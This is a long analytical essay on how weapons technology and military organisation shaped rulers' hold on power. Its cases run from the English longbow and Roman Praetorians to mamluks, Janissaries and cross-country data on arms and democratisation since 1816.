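Orwell listed the longbow as a democratic weapon. It was cheap and easy to make, and for more than a century it was the best missile weapon in Europe. Yet only England made it a mainstay of its armies. France and Scotland kept using the crossbow even after losing repeatedly to English archers.

Allen and Leeson (2015), in *Institutionally Constrained Technology Adoption*, attribute this to what the longbow required of a ruler. A crossbowman needs an expensive machine but little training, so a king can equip or hire a limited number of specialists. A longbowman needs years of practice. To have enough good archers in wartime, a king must get a large part of the male population to train in peacetime, and he cannot take their skill back afterwards as he could a crossbow. The main danger, in Allen and Leeson's account, is that a nobleman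 who wants the throne could recruit thousands of these trained archers; a peasant revolt is a lesser concern. Rulers therefore had to trade external security against internal security. Allen and Leeson argue that England was the only one of these countries stable enough to choose the better weapon.

The French chronicler Jean Juvénal des Ursins gives them some support. He reported that the crown encouraged archery in the late fourteenth century, so successfully that the archers would have been stronger than the princes and nobles if they had banded together. The crown then put a stop to it.

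English history is the main difficulty for Allen and Leeson's theory. Nobles deposed Richard II in 1399, midway through the longbow's great period, and rival branches of the royal family fought over the throne from 1455 to 1485 with large numbers of archers on both sides. Allen and Leeson can answer that England committed itself to the longbow under Edward III, who held the throne securely, and that the later civil wars show exactly the danger that French kings wanted to avoid. That is a good answer for the 1340s, but it doesn't explain why English kings kept requiring archery practice through decades of usurpation, when the theory implies that they should have stopped.

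The kings of Scotland and France also tried harder to get archers than the theory suggests. In 1424, under James I, the Scottish parliament ordered men to take up archery from the age of twelve. James was not a secure ruler, since a group of nobles murdered him thirteen years later. Charles VII of France put down a revolt by his own princes in 1440, and in 1448 he ordered parishes to supply a militia of "free archers", who served with bows or crossbows. Neither scheme produced archers comparable to England's. But if insecure kings wanted longbowmen and failed to get them, the obstacle may have been the lack of an archery tradition rather than fear of rebellion.

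The English archers' political gains are even harder to find. England had a high military participation ratio for the time, and its dominant weapon was cheap and in the hands of common men. By Orwell's rule, the common people should have had a chance. But the revolt of 1381 failed, and in 1430 Parliament restricted the vote in county elections to men with freehold land worth forty shillings a year. Andreski's theory fits this case better, because he expected little levelling where soldiers were firmly subordinate, and archers usually served under a lord or captain who had contracted to supply them.

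### Siege cannon and the crown

A medieval castle let its owner defy a king. A few dozen men behind high stone walls could hold out for months, and the besieging army might run out of food or money first. By the middle of the fifteenth century, heavy guns could breach such walls in days. According to Hariri and Wingender's *The Perils of Modern Arms*, part of the standard account of how the European state arose is that artillery strengthened rulers against the nobility.

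*War and the Birth of the Nation State* (1973), by the economic historian Richard Bean, argues that changes in warfare between about 1400 and 1600 raised the smallest size at which a state could defend itself, and that larger states with higher taxes absorbed the smaller ones. A siege train needed guns, powder, gunners and many draught animals, and few lords could afford one. Once walls no longer protected a small territory, it needed its own army to survive but could not pay for one. In Scotland, James II brought guns against the castles of the Douglas family in 1455 and destroyed the family's power.

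Cannon, however, helped anyone who could pay for them, not only kings. The dukes of Burgundy, who held some of their lands from the French king, had one of the finest artillery trains in Europe and used it to pursue a state of their own. In Germany in 1523, the guns that wrecked the castle of the rebellious knight Franz von Sickingen belonged to three regional princes, not to the emperor. Germany had plenty of cannon but remained divided among hundreds of rulers for nearly three centuries afterwards. Even the most famous royal success with cannon, Charles VII's recovery of Normandy in 1449 and 1450, was against English garrisons, and many towns negotiated a surrender.

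The advantage was also short-lived. Geoffrey Parker, in *The Military Revolution* (1988), stressed the new kind of fortress that Italian engineers developed in response to cannon. Its walls were low, thick and backed with earth, and angled bastions let the defenders fire along every face. By the 1530s a well-built fortress of this type could again hold up an army for months. Dutch rebels later used such defences against Spain, whose king was the richest in Europe. This limits Bean's argument but does not refute it, because the new fortresses were also very expensive. A city or a province could afford one, but the ordinary nobleman could afford neither the guns nor the bastions, and his castle never regained its military value.

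In France, at least, the crown seems to have used powers it had already won to pay for its superiority in artillery, and then used the guns to enlarge those powers. Charles VII claimed sole control over raising troops and the main direct tax in 1439 and set up permanent cavalry companies in 1445, both before the Normandy campaign.

### Disarming the Japanese countryside

Portuguese traders brought matchlock guns to Japan in 1543, during a time of civil war, and within a few decades Japanese warlords were fielding thousands of them. Toyotomi Hideyoshi, a man of humble birth who had risen through one warlord's army, controlled most of the country by 1588. He then ordered farmers to give up their swords, bows, spears and guns. He promised to use the metal for nails and clamps in a great hall for a statue of the Buddha, but he also openly gave another reason for the order, which was that armed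 farmers withheld taxes and plotted uprisings.

The Tokugawa family took power after Hideyoshi's death and governed as shoguns, or military rulers, from 1603 to 1868. Early in this period they brought the main gunsmiths under official control. Noel Perrin made the story famous in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). In his telling, a country that had mastered firearms chose to return to the sword, partly because the samurai, the hereditary warrior class, disliked a weapon that let a farmer kill a gentleman. He described a central licensing system that bought out the gunsmiths and deprived the trade of other orders.

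Specialists in Japanese history have not accepted this picture. David Howell's *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009) showed that guns remained widespread in the countryside throughout the period. Farmers used them to drive boar and deer from their crops, and officials registered them and treated them much like farm tools. Fujiki Hisashi, a historian of village life, argued that Hideyoshi's confiscation did more to set the samurai apart, by their right to wear two swords, than to disarm the villages. Regional lords also kept arsenals of guns. Armies stopped improving their firearms mainly because Japan had no major war between 1638 and the 1860s.

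If the critics are right, Tokugawa Japan neglected the gun because it was at peace, more than the reverse. Farmers protested often, sometimes in crowds of thousands, but very rarely shot at officials with the guns they had. This is hard to explain if access to weapons determines what a population will do.

Hideyoshi could disarm the farmers because he had already beaten or won over most of the lords who might have protected or recruited them. His monopoly, so far as it existed, was a result of political victory rather than its cause. It also covered only some of the regime's possible enemies. The Tokugawa let the regional lords keep their armies, and two of those lords' domains, Satsuma and Chōshū, led the forces that overthrew the shogunate in 1868.

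### The Seshat studies

Each of these cases was chosen because it seemed to illustrate a theory. Peter Turchin, who studies history with mathematical models, and a large group of collaborators have tried to avoid this by coding many societies in the same way. Their databank, Seshat, records features of past societies century by century. *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2022) drew on 373 societies in 35 regions, between 9600 BC and AD 1900. The team chose regions from ten parts of the world, including in each part at least one region where complex societies appeared early and one where they appeared late.

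They measured three outcomes. Scale combines a society's population, territory and largest settlement. Hierarchy is the average number of levels in its administration, army and settlements. Governance combines 11 signs of specialised government. They compared these outcomes with 17 possible causes from rival theories, including irrigation, trade, class divisions, religion, agriculture and war. Two concern weapons. One is a general index of military technology, built from 46 yes-or-no questions about metals, projectiles, hand weapons, armour, animals and fortifications. The other records whether a society had iron, cavalry or both.

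To separate cause from correlation, the team used conditions in one century to predict a society's complexity in the next, controlling for its existing complexity. They compared more than 100,000 combinations of possible causes, penalizing those with more variables. Iron and cavalry had the strongest effect on all three outcomes, and agriculture also had an effect. The general weapons index helped predict hierarchy and governance, but its effect on scale was not statistically significant. The public works and trade theories did badly. Models that combined them with agriculture fitted worse than the best model by 23 to 63 points, on a measure where a gap of 10 leaves a model with essentially no support.

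Their equation for scale gives an idea of the size of the effect:

next century's scale = −0.24 + 1.2 × scale − 0.04 × scale² + 0.10 × farm yield + 0.00002 × years of farming + 0.16 × iron and cavalry

The last variable is 0 for a society with neither technology, 1 with one of them and 2 with both. One unit of scale stands for a tenfold difference in size. Acquiring both technologies adds 0.32 to a society's scale, which roughly doubles its size within a century. Larger societies in the model keep much of their size, so the gain builds up, and with these rounded coefficients a society levels off at more than ten times its former size. The historical pattern is similar. In each major part of Eurasia, empires of about three million square kilometres appeared three or four centuries after cavalry did, and the maximum size then stayed near that level for almost two thousand years.

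*Rise of the war machines* (Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues, 2021) used the same databank to test whether large states produced better weapons, rather than the reverse. A society's size and administrative sophistication did not help to predict its later weapons. World population, closeness to the Silk Routes across Eurasia, and the earlier arrival of iron and cavalry did. Cavalry is the clearest example of a military advance that did not come from large states, because stateless people on the steppe north of the Black and Caspian Seas invented mounted warfare, and empires such as China had to go to great lengths to get enough horses.

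That single origin also weakens the evidence. If mounted warfare began once and spread along connected routes, its arrival in many regions is closer to one long event than to many separate experiments, and anything else that travelled the same routes could explain part of the effect. The Inca pose a different problem, because they built a vast empire with neither iron nor horses. Turchin and colleagues point to the llama as a transport animal. The historian Walter Scheidel is sympathetic to the project, but in *Toward a New Universal History?* (2026) he thinks that llamas do little to explain so large and diverse an empire.

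Other critics distrust the data. Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos (2026), in *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, recount the worst episode. A 2019 paper in *Nature*, by a team that included several of Seshat's architects, reported that belief in moralising gods followed the rise of complex societies. Most of the relevant data points were missing, and the team had recorded the gaps as evidence that the belief was absent. The result reversed when other researchers used only the observed data, and the paper was retracted in 2021. Purzycki, Bendixen and Lightner (2023), in *Coding, causality, and statistical craft*, also criticised a later Seshat paper on religion, from its data production to its modelling. The weapons studies instead filled gaps in the data on possible causes with multiple sets of plausible estimates, which is standard practice, and the 2021 study did not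 fill in the weapons index when that was the outcome. The weapons studies still rely on the same kind of expert coding.

The larger limit for the question of who rules is that the studies measured scale and hierarchy, which do not show whether a particular dynasty or class stayed in power. An empire can keep its size and its ranks of officials even if its rulers are repeatedly murdered. Turchin and colleagues also use the weapons index as a stand-in for the intensity of war between neighbours, and their explanation is that war weeded out small and badly organised states. This theory is about competitors who all have good weapons, and a group with a true military monopoly would face none of that pressure. The 2021 study lists the effect of weapons on equality and citizens' rights among the subjects for future research.

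### Choosing cases and finding causes

Historians can test the claim that a weapon caused a political change by looking at places that adopted the weapon without undergoing the change. Etruscan cities in Italy adopted hoplite equipment, but aristocratic families continued to rule them. The Byzantine army used stirrups by about 600, more than a century before Charles Martel's campaigns, and the empire continued to pay its soldiers through a central administration. These cases show that neither weapon was enough by itself to cause the political change, though each may still have contributed to it in Greece or France.

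The weapons that became famous are also a biased sample. The crossbow let a man with little training kill an armoured knight, and a Church council condemned its use against Christians in 1139. In principle, it was as likely as the hoplite shield to overturn a warrior aristocracy. No comparable revolution followed, so there is no well-known theory of how the crossbow freed the commoner, and nobody counts it as a counterexample to the general rule.

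Rulers could choose which weapons to adopt, which makes it harder to tell whether weapons shaped politics or politics shaped weapons. *Political Legitimacy and Technology Adoption* (Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin 2011) models a ruler who rejects a useful technology because it would weaken the people who make his rule seem legitimate. In Allen and Leeson's account, kings similarly reject a useful weapon because they fear usurpers. Where this happens, widely held weapons will appear under secure rulers and restricted weapons under insecure ones, even if the weapons had no political effect. The Seshat finding that a state's size and sophistication do not predict its weapons only partly addresses this problem, because neither measures how secure a ruler felt. With one observation per century, the data could also easily miss a few decades of reluctance to adopt a weapon.

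Hawaii is closer to a clean test because the weapons came from outside, so Hawaiian institutions cannot have led to their invention. The islands were divided among several chiefdoms when James Cook's expedition landed in 1778. Turchin and colleagues note that very soon after Western arms became available, the chief Kamehameha used them to unite the whole archipelago in one kingdom. But foreign ships traded guns to his rivals as well. The guns may explain why someone was able to unite the islands after generations of stalemate, but Kamehameha must have been the one to do it partly because of his alliances, advisers and luck.

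## Palace guards and slave soldiers who removed rulers

Hideyoshi needed soldiers to take swords from farmers. Some rulers went further and concentrated force in a professional corps that lived close to the palace and depended on them for pay. The best-known examples are the Praetorian Guard of Rome, the Mamluks of Egypt and the Janissaries of the Ottoman Empire. All three killed or deposed rulers they had sworn to protect, yet the states they served lasted for centuries.

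### The Praetorians and the legions

Augustus, the first Roman emperor, made the Praetorian Guard his permanent escort in 27 BC. Its several thousand men earned more and served shorter terms than the legionaries on the frontiers, and no other force near the capital could match them. In AD 41 some of the Guard's officers murdered the emperor Caligula. The Senate talked of restoring the Republic, which would have had no use for the Guard. Meanwhile, guardsmen found Caligula's uncle Claudius hiding behind a curtain and proclaimed him emperor, and he gave them a bonus worth five years' pay.

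The most notorious episode came in AD 193. Cassius Dio, a senator who was in Rome at the time, described it in *Roman History* (translated 1927). After the Guard's commander helped to kill the emperor Commodus, the guardsmen accepted as emperor an elderly general, Pertinax, who promised each of them 12,000 sesterces. The treasury held only a million, so Pertinax paid them by auctioning Commodus's statues, weapons and horses. But he also stopped the soldiers from plundering, and they suspected that they would lose their other privileges next. After he had ruled for 87 days, about 200 of them walked into the palace with drawn swords. Dio thought that Pertinax could probably have had them killed, since he had the night guard and cavalry at hand. Pertinax went out to reason with them instead, and one of them struck him down.

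Two men then bid for the throne at the Guard's camp, one inside the walls and the other shouting from the gate. Didius Julianus, who was outside, won by offering each guardsman 25,000 sesterces. For a guard of 5,000 to 10,000 men, that came to between 125 and 250 million sesterces. Dio had often opposed Julianus in court and feared him, so he was not a neutral witness. According to an entry in the digital library Perseids, the historian Barthold Niebuhr could not believe that the two men had bid against each other.

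The Guard was the strongest force only within a few days' march of Rome. Three provincial commanders, each with three legions and many foreign troops, rebelled against Julianus. Septimius Severus, the nearest of them, marched on the city. The Senate changed sides, and Julianus died after 66 days in power, according to Livius' *Didius Julianus*. Severus tricked the guardsmen into parading unarmed, dismissed them and filled the corps with his own legionaries. The new guardsmen killed emperors too, including Elagabalus in 222. Constantine abolished the Guard in 312, but emperors still had to fear their field armies.

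### How long emperors lasted

The aerospace engineer Joseph Saleh studied emperors much as engineers study machine parts, by measuring how long each one lasted before it failed. Failure here meant a violent death. Saleh's 2019 study covers the 69 rulers of the unified empire from Augustus to Theodosius, who died in 395. Georgia Tech (2020), Saleh's university, gives the share who died violently as 62 per cent, or 43 men. With the numbers rounded, his formula for the share who have escaped a violent death after *t* years of rule is

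S(*t*) = 0.876 exp[−(*t*/12.8)<sup>0.618</sup>] + 0.124 exp[−(*t*/14.8)<sup>13.4</sup>].

The exponent in the first term is below one, so the danger falls as a reign goes on. The large exponent in the second term adds a brief rise in danger around the fifteenth year. By this formula, about 16 per cent of emperors die violently in their first year and 37 per cent within five years.

The formula eventually reaches zero, which implies that every emperor who reigned long enough would be killed. *Power laws in the Roman Empire* (Ramos, Costa and colleagues, 2020) corrects this by assuming that some emperors, about a quarter by its estimate, would never have died violently. In this version, the risk of violent death falls for the first 13 years of a reign and then jumps. Few emperors reigned that long, so the jump is based on a small number of deaths. The high risk early in a reign is better supported,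 and it would make sense if new emperors did not yet know which commanders they could trust.

Saleh concluded that the main cause of the killings was the ambitions of individuals rather than the legions or the system of government. His data cannot support that conclusion because they cover only when and how emperors died, not what the soldiers wanted or received. The 43 deaths also include suicides and deaths in battle against foreign enemies, and these are hard to classify. Nero, for example, killed himself in 68, but only after the Guard had deserted him.

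*Causes of Death Among the Caesars* (Retief and Cilliers, 2005) compares 77 Roman emperors from before and after AD 193. The average reign fell from 12.7 years to 6.0, and the share of emperors who were murdered or executed rose from a third to 56 per cent. The change fits field armies' growing role in choosing emperors, but the earlier group has only 18 men, and the later one lived through worse invasions and epidemics.

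Saleh's study includes 69 emperors, while Retief and Cilliers' includes 77. The totals differ partly because the studies cover different periods, but historians also disagree about which short-lived claimants were emperors. Causes of death can be uncertain too. Ancient writers reported that lightning killed the emperor Carus in 283, but some modern historians suspect his officers killed him.

### Rain on the frontier

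If emperors depended on soldiers, anything that made soldiers desperate should have put emperors in danger. Christian and Elbourne (2018), in *Shocks to military support and subsequent assassinations in Ancient Rome*, tested this using rainfall. Frontier troops ate mostly local grain because moving food overland was slow, so a dry year could leave them hungry and ready to mutiny, which would weaken the emperor's support. Christian and Elbourne compared rainfall, estimated from tree rings in France and Germany, with mutinies and assassinations between 27 BC and AD 476.

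A 20 per cent fall in rainfall raised the likelihood of an assassination the next year by 0.11 standard deviations, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Why Roman Emperors Were More Likely to Be Assassinated During Droughts*. The study counts about a fifth of 82 emperors as assassinated, or roughly 16 in five centuries, which is a risk of about 3 per cent a year. A drop in rainfall of this size would raise that risk to about 5 per cent.

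Low rainfall also predicted mutinies on the frontier. As a check, the researchers tested the following year's rainfall, which cannot have caused an earlier murder, and found no significant relationship. This makes a coincidence less likely but doesn't establish that hungry soldiers were the link, a problem the Yale historian Joseph Manning raised in Live Science's *The Weird Reason Roman Emperors Were Assassinated*. In the same article, the historian Jonathan Conant pointed out that most of the assassinations happened in the third century, when Rome also had inflation, disease and foreign wars.

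Christian's example, Vitellius, is a poor one. He died in a dry year, AD 69, but the armies that overthrew him had declared for his rival Vespasian in the east and on the Danube, far from where the tree-ring data came from. Britain is a better case, because researchers at the University of Cambridge linked severe drought there to a partial military rebellion in the fourth century. Neither study is much evidence about the Praetorians, who ate grain shipped to Rome from Africa and Egypt.

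### Slaves who became sultans

Recruiting guards with no family or following in the country did not reliably spare rulers Rome's troubles. In the ninth century the caliphs in Iraq built up a guard of Turkish slaves from the steppe. Such a soldier was called a mamluk, Arabic for "owned", and he owed his training, career and eventual freedom to his master. Turkish soldiers soon turned on their masters and murdered the caliph al-Mutawakkil in 861.

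Al-Salih, an Ayyubid sultan of Egypt, bought large numbers of mamluks in the 1240s and quartered many of them on an island in the Nile. He died in late 1249, as a French crusading army was advancing on Cairo. His mamluks helped defeat the army, but his son and heir, Turanshah, brought his own followers and began giving them the best posts. On 2 May 1250 the mamluks murdered Turanshah, and within months one of them, Aybak, was sultan.

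These soldiers seem to have been loyal to the man who bought them, but their loyalty did not pass to his son, who had his own men to reward. The same problem recurred once mamluks ruled, because each new sultan promoted soldiers he had bought himself, which gave his predecessor's men a reason to conspire. A sultan could be overthrown even after a victory. Sultan Qutuz defeated the Mongols at Ayn Jalut in September 1260, and within weeks Baybars, one of his commanders, had killed him and taken the throne.

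The Mamluk regime lasted from 1250 to 1517, even though its nearly fifty sultans averaged only five to six years each. England had 13 kings in the same period. The way the Mamluks held land helps explain why the regime survived so many changes of ruler. The political scientist Lisa Blaydes describes how they controlled most of Egypt's farmland as a group and gave individuals grants that the state could take back. A conspirator who brought down a sultan could hand out his rivals' estates, but only if the grant system survived. The sons of mamluks could not usually inherit their fathers' places, so the corps kept importing new recruits who stood to gain from the same system.

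After al-Nasir Muhammad died in 1341, the Mamluk commanders put twelve of his descendants on the throne in 41 years, several of them children, and mostly governed in their names. Because the commanders stayed in power, most of these successions do not count as regime change, but the murder of Turanshah and the Ottoman conquest of 1517 do.

### The Janissaries

The Ottoman army that conquered Egypt also had slave soldiers, an infantry force called the Janissaries. The sultans began to recruit them in the fourteenth century, at first from prisoners and then by taking boys from Christian families in the Balkans. The boys converted to Islam, trained for years and, in the early period, could not marry while they served.

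The Janissaries were already influencing the succession by 1512, when their support let Selim I force his father, Bayezid II, to abdicate. For most of the following century, however, new sultans had their brothers killed, which left discontented soldiers with few other princes to enthrone. Ahmed I spared his brother Mustafa in 1603, and later sultans more often confined their male relatives in the palace. Confinement was more humane, but it kept potential replacements for the sultan close to the throne.

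In 1622 the Janissaries rebelled against Ahmed's son Osman II because they believed he planned to raise a new army to replace them. They brought his uncle Mustafa out of confinement and made him sultan, and Osman was strangled. Janissaries also took part in the revolts that removed sultans in 1648, 1687, 1703, 1730 and 1807. Each time, another member of the Ottoman family took the throne, and the dynasty outlasted the corps by almost a century.

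By the eighteenth century many Janissaries in Istanbul were also craftsmen or shopkeepers, with families and neighbours who shared their grievances. Baki Tezcan therefore argues in *The Second Ottoman Empire* (2010) that their revolts were a limit on royal power, not just military disorder. If he is right, some of these depositions were much like uprisings, and counting them all as palace coups in a dataset would obscure that.

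Selim III lost his throne in 1807 because he had built a separate, European-style army. His cousin Mahmud II prepared more carefully. In 1808, while Janissaries were attacking the palace, Mahmud had his half-brother killed. This left him the only surviving male of the dynasty, so the rebels could not replace him without giving up the Ottoman family. He then spent years putting loyal men in command of the Janissary corps, strengthening the artillery and winning over the religious scholars. When the Janissaries mutinied against a new drilled force in June 1826, he relied on another armed body, the artillery, to shell their barracks. Thousands died, and he abolished the corps within days.

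### Reigns in Europe and the Islamic world

*The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise* (Blaydes and Chaney, 2013) compares how long monarchs ruled in Western Europe and the Islamic world before 1500. Reigns were similar in length in the eighth century, but after that Christian kings ruled increasingly longer than Muslim sultans. *Feudalism as a contested concept*, an essay on the Broadstreet blog, attributes this partly to the kings becoming less likely to be overthrown.

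Blaydes and Chaney trace the difference to how rulers raised armies. A European king got his soldiers from landholders, who could refuse him, so he had to bargain with them and accept limits on his power. Nobles with a say in government had less reason to get rid of the king. A sultan with imported soldiers could ignore the local landowners, who therefore never became strong enough to restrain him or to protect him from his soldiers.

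The argument is plausible, but the two regions it compares differed in many other ways, including their laws of succession. *Delivering Stability* (Kokkonen and Sundell 2014) argues that inheritance by the eldest son protected European kings because it gave the elite a known heir who could reward their loyalty later and was young enough to wait. *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death* reports that this rule was associated with fewer coups and longer reigns in 27 European monarchies between 1000 and 1800. Mamluk commanders respected no such rule, so the effects of slave soldiers and of uncertain succession are hard to separate.

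Evidence from China fits poorly with the feudal half of the theory. Wang (2018), in *Sons and Lovers*, studied more than 1,000 monarchs in China and Europe and found that Chinese rulers stayed in power about as long as European ones, even though China lacked Europe's feudal bargains. Long reigns therefore did not require feudalism, although slave soldiers could still have shortened reigns in the Islamic world. Medieval historians also dispute whether Europe had a "feudal revolution". *The 'Feudal Revolution' After All* recounts how Dominique Barthélemy and others challenged the idea in the early 1990s because they thought it drew too sharp a line between the public order of Charlemagne's successors and the local lordships that followed.

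Reign dates are better recorded than most facts about the Middle Ages, but they are not always reliable. When Blaydes and Chaney extended their comparison to other regions, they left out rulers before AD 300 because a suspicious number were recorded as having reigned for exactly 30 years.

### Guards who stayed loyal

Some elite guards served for generations and rarely killed the rulers who employed them. From 988, Byzantine emperors relied on the Varangian Guard, which recruited first from the Rus and Scandinavia and later also from England. It had a reputation for loyalty, although some of its men joined the rising that overthrew Michael V in 1042. Swiss guards have protected the popes since 1506, and most of those on duty when an imperial army sacked Rome in 1527 died while Clement VII escaped.

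Foreign birth alone cannot explain this, since the Mamluks were foreigners too. The size of the force probably mattered more. A few hundred Swiss could have murdered a pope, but they could not have governed Rome or chosen his successor. The Varangians served beside larger Byzantine armies whose generals would have had their own candidates for the throne. The Mamluks were the core of the Egyptian army and controlled most of the land that paid for it, so nobody in Egypt could punish them for taking power.

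A loyal guard may be too small to save its ruler. Byzantine generals overthrew several emperors whom the Varangian Guard served. In Paris in August 1792, hundreds of Louis XVI's Swiss Guards died after a crowd and militia attacked his palace, and the monarchy fell.

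## Cross-country data on weapons and regime survival since 1816

The guards of Rome, Cairo and Istanbul are famous because they turned on their rulers, so they are weak evidence of what weapons do for an ordinary government. Better evidence comes from comparing many countries over a long period, including those where nothing dramatic happened. Hariri and Wingender, a political scientist and an economist at the University of Copenhagen, worked out which states had which weapons from the early nineteenth century onwards, then checked which autocracies became democracies. The better-armed autocracies democratised less often, apparently because protest movements seldom succeeded against them. Better arms gave no measurable protection against military coups.

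### Counting weapons

*Arms Diffusion, War, and Repression* (Hariri and Wingender 2025) sorts 29 technologies into seven groups: small arms, machine guns, artillery, tanks, fighter aircraft, combat helicopters and armed drones. A weapon was included if it was new in kind, as the first tank was, or if it clearly outperformed older models on a measurable feature, such as range or rate of fire, and then came into wide use. The data run from 1816 to 2023 and cover every independent state except present-day countries with fewer than half a million people, hardly any of which have armed forces.

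The data come from about 500 sources, including declassified intelligence reports, the trade registers of arms makers such as Krupp and Colt, and old newspaper articles on arms deals. Hariri and Wingender know the exact year of adoption, or that it fell outside the period, for 95.5 per cent of state-weapon pairs.

The data record whether a state used each weapon in a given year, but not how many it had, because sources before the twentieth century rarely mention quantities. Hariri and Wingender think this loses little information, since armies prefer standard equipment and replace old weapons quickly. Russia, for example, adopted a new magazine rifle in 1891 and had two million within five years. The argument is good for rifles but weaker for tanks and aircraft, because a poor government can own just a dozen of them for decades.

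To compare whole arsenals, Hariri and Wingender add up the weapons. The index for state *i* in year *t* is

*I*<sub>it</sub> = Σ<sub>j</sub> *d*<sub>ijt</sub>,

where *d*<sub>ijt</sub> is 1 if the state uses technology *j* or a more advanced one from the same group, and 0 otherwise. An army with box-magazine rifles, for example, scores six points for small arms, because that rifle is sixth in its group and the army gets credit for the five older types. Automatic machine guns add two more points.

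This count ranks states correctly if they all adopt weapons in the same order, which they mostly do. It also gives every step equal weight, so fighter aircraft can contribute seven points and combat helicopters only two, although a helicopter is far more useful against a crowd than the latest fighter jet. The index is therefore a reasonable measure of how modern an arsenal is, but only a rough measure of how well a government could disperse a crowd.

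The data set has since grown to 31 technologies, according to the *Data Sets* page of the Correlates of War Project, which hosts it. The 2023 and 2025 papers on democracy use 29. *Introducing the COW Arms Technology Data, 1816–2023* (2026), the journal article on the new version, sorts the technologies into eight groups and includes ballistic missiles.

### After a protest movement begins

Hariri and Wingender used the NAVCO database to date organised campaigns against autocratic governments since 1900. They followed each country from five years before the start of a campaign to five years after it, and estimated how much likelier the country was to become a democracy than in the year before the campaign began. They did this separately for the better-armed and worse-armed halves of the world's autocracies.

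In this study, a regime counts as "better-armed" if its weapons were more advanced than expected given its income, the year and its own usual level. A poor autocracy with second-hand tanks can therefore fall into the better-armed half while a richer one with newer tanks does not.

In the worse-armed half, the chance of democratisation was about 15 percentage points higher one year after a campaign began. It was also higher in the second year for those that had not yet democratised, and stayed up until the fifth. In the better-armed half, the rise after one year was small and statistically insignificant, and after that the estimates were close to zero. (One sentence in the paper has the two groups the wrong way round, as does a caption in the university's press article, but the paper's graph is clear.)

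The longer record since 1816 fits this. After adjusting for income, democratisation was about twice as frequent in the worse-armed half. Most of the gap, however, comes from the years before the Second World War and after 1989. One possible reason is that, during the Cold War, the superpowers kept many client governments in power with money, advisers and sometimes troops, which would have made the clients' own arsenals less important.

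It is hard to know how protests that never started affect the evidence. If modern arms deter most people from protesting, the campaigns that do begin under well-armed regimes should be the most determined ones, and their failure would be stronger evidence that weapons help regimes survive. But people also tend to rise up when they see a government weakening. A bankrupt government may stop buying weapons and lose control of the country at the same time, and then its old weapons would look like the reason it fell.

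The choice of outcome also matters. The event study counts a movement as successful only if democracy follows, so replacing one autocracy with another counts as a failure. The Shah of Iran had American F-14 fighters, among the most advanced in the world, when the revolution drove him out in 1979. Because another autocracy followed, the study does not treat his fall as evidence that modern weapons can fail to protect a ruler.

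Uprisings seem to matter for democratisation in particular. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Modern arms technologies help autocratic rulers stay in power* (2023), they contributed to two in three successful democratisations between 1820 and 2010. Djuve and colleagues' figure of 5 per cent is much smaller partly because it covers every kind of regime breakdown, not just democratisations. Separate research described by Democratic Audit used droughts to isolate the effect of riots, since a drought can set off unrest even when the government has done nothing new. It found that riots raised the probability of democratic change by 16.7 percentage points. That is close to the 15 points for worse-armed autocracies, although the drought study did not divide countries by their weapons.

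### Using the neighbours' weapons

A simple correlation between arms and democracy could mislead in either direction. Rulers who feel threatened may buy more weapons, so weapons may be correlated with unrest even if they help suppress it. Rulers who are secure for other reasons, such as oil money, may also buy more weapons, which would then appear to provide the security that comes from the oil money.

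In *Jumping the Gun*, Hariri and Wingender tried to solve this with an instrumental variable. This is something that affects how well armed a government is but has no other influence on whether the country democratises. They used the weapons of other countries, giving nearby ones more weight because arms tend to spread from neighbour to neighbour. In simplified form, the score of country *i* for weapon *j* in year *t* is

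*Z*<sub>ijt</sub> = Σ<sub>k</sub>(*d*<sub>kjt</sub> / *D*<sub>ik</sub>) ÷ Σ<sub>k</sub>(1 / *D*<sub>ik</sub>),

where *k* runs over all other countries and *D*<sub>ik</sub> is the distance to each. Imagine a world with only two other countries, one 500 kilometres away and one 2,000. The nearer one counts four times as much. If it alone has machine guns, the score is 0.8, and if only the distant one has them, the score is 0.2.

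The next step is to predict each country's arsenal from such scores. The prediction uses only what other governments have bought, so a ruler's private fears and oil revenues do not enter it. Countries with a larger predicted arsenal democratised less often. The University of Copenhagen puts the effect at about 1.3 percentage points a year between the autocracies with the most advanced arms today and those with the least advanced.

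This effect adds up over a long reign, though even an autocracy with modern arms could still become a democracy. If, hypothetically, a badly armed autocracy has a 2.5 per cent chance of democratising each year, a well-armed one has a 1.2 per cent chance. After twenty years, the badly armed autocracy would have about a 40 per cent chance of having become a democracy, and the well-armed one about 21 per cent.

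This all assumes that neighbours' weapons affect a country's regime only through the country's own weapons. Some violations of this assumption would not hurt the argument. Countries near Western Europe got modern weapons early, but they also had democratic neighbours early, which should have made them more democratic and led Hariri and Wingender to underestimate the effect of weapons. Another violation is more of a problem because it follows from their own theory. If weapons help neighbouring autocrats survive and democracy spreads across borders, a country may stay autocratic because its neighbours did, whatever weapons it has.

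Hariri and Wingender tested for some other routes and found that their instrument did not correlate with income, trade, wars or smaller military disputes. Sen, Maitra and Cameron were less sure after repeating the analysis for the Institute for Replication, which checks published research (*A Comment on Jumping The Gun*, 2023). They shuffled the instrument's values at random 1,000 times and counted how often a shuffled version was as strongly related to each factor as the real one. This happened 21 times for wars, once for income and never for trade or military disputes, so by this test the instrument is related to all four.

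The result for income is the least worrying, because the main analysis controls for income. Trade and military disputes are more of a problem, since either could affect democratisation by itself. But Sen and colleagues shuffled the finished instrument because rebuilding it each time would have taken about ten days of computing. Neighbouring countries have similar values on such a measure, and shuffling breaks up these clusters, which can make chance correlations look rarer than they are. Their test is a good reason to be cautious about the instrument, but it does not refute it.

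The main results held up better. Sen and colleagues gave newer weapons more weight, so that in 2000 a weapon adopted in 1900 counted one-hundredth as much as one adopted in 1999. The estimates barely changed, though some became less statistically significant. Leaving out any single country, decade or world region also made little difference. Because Sen and colleagues used Hariri and Wingender's data, they could not check whether the weapons had been recorded correctly.

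### Why coups are the exception

In the 2023 paper, advanced arms lowered the risk of every form of regime change except military coups, with which they had no correlation. That exception may matter more to a dictator than the other results, because insiders have removed far more dictators than crowds have, though those insiders were not always soldiers. By Svolik's figures, a weapon that ended all uprisings and all public pressure for democracy would have prevented only about a fifth of the removals he studied.

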